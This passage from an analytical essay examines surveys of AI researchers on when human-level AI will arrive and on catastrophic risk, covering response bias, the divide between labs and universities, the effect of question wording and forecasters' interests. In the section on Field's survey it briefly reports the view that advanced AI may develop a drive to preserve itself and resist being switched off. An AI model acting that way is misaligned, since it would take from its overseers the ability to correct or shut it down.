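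Publication filters opinion a second time, since few people write a book to predict that little will change soon. AI Impacts found a gap of roughly a decade between surveys and public statements, but it varied from 0 to 23 years. The guide calls this comparison "very cursory", and it did not control for most other differences. The AI scientist Nils Nilsson thought that researchers who remembered the field's broken promises tried to stay respectable, for instance by concentrating on "weak AI". This caution could instead make their predicted dates later.

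Predictions of near dates keep appearing partly because the people who expect AI soon are the most likely to publish, and a large enough group will always include someone who expects it within twenty years. But hardly anyone published a date from 1971 to 1992, so this selection effect depends on how many optimists there are and whether anyone wants to hear from them.

### Who answers surveys

Surveys can include people who haven't published predictions, but they still choose whether to reply. Only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited replied, and the rate ranged from 65% at the AGI conference to 10% in a Greek association of AI researchers. Two of their four groups came from conferences they had organised or hosted, and those two groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses.

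Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied moves the mean date for even odds of HLMI only from 2081 to about 2087, but lowers the mean chance of an existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%. This calculation assumes that those who replied were typical of their groups, which is doubtful for the Greek association. Still, uneven response seems to have distorted the poll's estimate of the danger more than its estimate of the date.

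The 2023 survey had a much larger sample, but its 15% response rate means the results could in principle be enormously biased. Of the researchers who responded, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did.

Grace and colleagues compared public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Most of these traits had no significant link to predictions about HLMI, but region did. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to reply, so the published date may be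 a little too late.

Public information can't show whether someone skipped a survey because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined, as Dreyfus had declined Müller and Bostrom's survey. Dietterich objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard.

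Mitchell's guess fits the low response rate among highly cited researchers, but seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Dietterich's case is more worrying. If all 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing were sceptics leaving in protest, counting them would lower the 38% to about 32%. This estimate excludes sceptics who recognised the survey from the invitation and never opened it.

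### Labs, universities and two pictures of AI

Researchers may also keep their beliefs because they mostly talk to people who share them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, about 10% of those emailed, whether they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that anyone could switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

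Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas behind the worry. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

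The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these ideas, so Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool also has little reason to read about its drives, so the scepticism may have come first. Field had respondents read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a mild test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument.

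The clusters also overlap more than their names suggest, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the study. They disagreed much more strongly than academics with the claim that people can always switch AI off (1.3 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). Because the sample was so small, their answers may have made the clusters look more distinct.

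Interviews give a better idea of how such a divide might last. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 researchers, mostly from universities and the leading AI companies, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at the companies said they regularly discussed AI improving itself and that their leaders encouraged this. Most of them saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student said that people who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

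The two groups also drew on different experience. Company researchers had watched arguments against rapid progress fail every couple of years, while academics pointed to decades of overpromising in the field. Several interviewees said that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies. If so, views within each group become more uniform even if nobody changes their mind.

This evidence is limited because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal networks and recommendations. Some participants also didn't fit the pattern, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, so most of the disagreement was about speed and obstacles. METR's measurements a year later support the company researchers' view on whether AI would soon accelerate AI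 research, and these researchers may simply have had better information.

### When nobody mentions extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London thought that earlier surveys had led researchers to focus on catastrophe by asking how likely it was. In the summer of 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, offered no payment, and got a response rate of 7.6%. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. A researcher then sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

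Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, less often than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%). Karanam, the team's main coder, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share was about the same in universities and industry. He also notes that the figure is incomplete because other respondents wrote about controlling advanced AI. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety and human disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%.

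Experts' answers depend a good deal on the form of the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked their three main concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24, and not much more than a quarter of them picked any one concern.

| Survey | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Name their one biggest worry | 3.4% named existential risk |
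| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 | Pick three of 24 risks | 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Rate how much concern 11 scenarios deserve | 86% said "substantial" or "extreme" for false information, the highest share |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Give a probability of extinction or similar loss of power | 41% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on wording |

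These results are compatible, and they seem to differ mainly because the survey questions differed. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Of the eleven scenarios that respondents to the 2023 survey rated, false information came first and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh.

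The survey data from O'Donovan and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology and not as potential superintelligence. A person's biggest worry is weak evidence of what they expect to happen, and 51% of respondents agreed that AGI, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their biggest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't, and the second group was five times as likely to name hype. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so people who expect AGI don't always want to slow it down.

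### What people gain from a prediction

Sociologists who study expectations treat forecasts as part of how people build technology. Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed this work in 2006. A researcher's promise attracts funders, recruits and partner companies. Once they have committed themselves, they expect results, and everyone involved has a reason to keep repeating the promise. Moore's law is a standard example, because chip makers planned their research around the predicted doubling and so helped to bring it about. Forecasts of AGI may also help to fulfil themselves by attracting investment in the computing power that makes AI improve, and this investment can benefit the forecasters too.

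Some evidence counts against the cruder charge that AI companies' forecasts are marketing. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed made this charge, arguing that investors reward companies for exaggeration, while reviewers reward academics for criticism. Forecasts made mainly to sell should turn out much too high, but in Todd's scoring, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public, who had nothing to sell, missed by the most. If the forecasts were marketing, we would also expect staff to be more sceptical in private, as tobacco companies were about their public statements on smoking. But the company researchers in the interviews took AI improving itself seriously even when speaking anonymously, and Anthropic's staff expect far more of AI than the public does.

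This is good evidence that many people in the companies believe what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right about superintelligence. Todd's scoring covers eighteen months of unusually fast progress, when anyone who usually makes bold predictions would have scored well. Staff may also find a forecast easier to believe if they stand to gain from it.

Sceptics can have interests too. Seth Baum, who helped run the 2009 survey of AGI researchers, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did about the harm of smoking. He thought most scepticism at the time was honest, but that such a campaign would be easy because the subject was uncertain and there were already sincere sceptics to draw on. So far, the leaders of several large AI companies have instead predicted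 superintelligence in public.

Forecasters' interests can explain either optimism or scepticism after the fact. Optimism appeals to investors, scepticism may keep regulators away, and even a warning of extinction makes a product sound powerful. Survey organisers have commitments too. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, which led some researchers to distrust its questions about extinction. Grace replied to Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. O'Donovan and colleagues began with an interest in making AI research more democratic. Knowing these commitments helps readers decide which questions to read closely, but not whether the answers are accurate.

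### Religious patterns

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others take their pattern from the much older tradition of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, the present world is flawed, a radical break will soon replace it with a better one, and people will leave their bodies behind for perfected ones. In the modern version, they do this by uploading their minds to computers. Geraci also thought that such books raised the prestige of robotics and AI and helped the fields win funding.

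The resemblance is real, particularly in writing about immortality, but an idea's origin does not show whether it is true. Anyone can check Chalmers's premises without knowing what he believes about heaven. But if people would believe in a coming transformation whatever the evidence, the number of believers is not much of a reason to join them.

Geraci's thesis is hard to test directly, but the evidence fits poorly with some natural extensions of it. If people chose dates out of hope for personal salvation, they should predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them. The collected predictions of human-level AI show little sign of this. If the dates depended on growing up with Christian or Jewish ideas, respondents educated in Asia should not expect HLMI earlier than everyone else, yet they expect it eleven years earlier. These results don't refute Geraci's reading of Moravec and Kurzweil,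 but they suggest that it explains a style of popular writing better than it explains what AI researchers expect.

### New people or changed minds

Most of these social explanations imply that opinion changes largely as people come and go, while those who stay keep their views. One can separate the two effects. Suppose two surveys of equal size share a fraction *s* of their respondents. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the average dates those people give the first and second time, *L* the average of the people who left, and *N* the average of the newcomers. The overall average then changes by

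*s*(*A*₂ − *A*₁) + (1 − *s*)(*N* − *L*).

The first term measures how much forecasters changed their minds, and the second measures the effect of new forecasters replacing old ones. A stable average may mean that both terms are near zero or that they cancel out.

Most of the 13-year shift toward earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys must have come from researchers who revised their expectations. Each survey invited people who had published in the previous year, so the population also changed. But if half of it had stayed the same and nobody had changed their mind, the newcomers would have had to name dates 26 years earlier on average than the people they replaced to produce that shift. Nothing suggests that researchers who published in 2021 and those who published in 2022 differed by nearly that much.

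Few of the computer scientists Michie polled in 1972 can have answered Müller and Bostrom's survey some forty years later, so any similarity between the two groups' predictions reflects what newcomers came to believe. The newcomers might have inherited their predecessors' expectations, or made similar guesses because they also lacked evidence.

Zhang and colleagues questioned one panel twice, and its predicted date moved later while the wider group's barely changed. This is closer to what hidden replacement would look like, but the panel was too small to rule out chance.

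A better test would be to ask researchers who move from universities to AI companies for their forecasts before and after the move. If they already expected AI early, selection explains the divide. If their forecasts change afterwards, their new colleagues or new information changed their minds. Comparing them with applicants who were turned down would help to show how much the job itself mattered. Many researchers have also taken part in the conference surveys more than once, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a fourth round in 2024, so matching their answers across rounds would show how often the same person has changed their mind.
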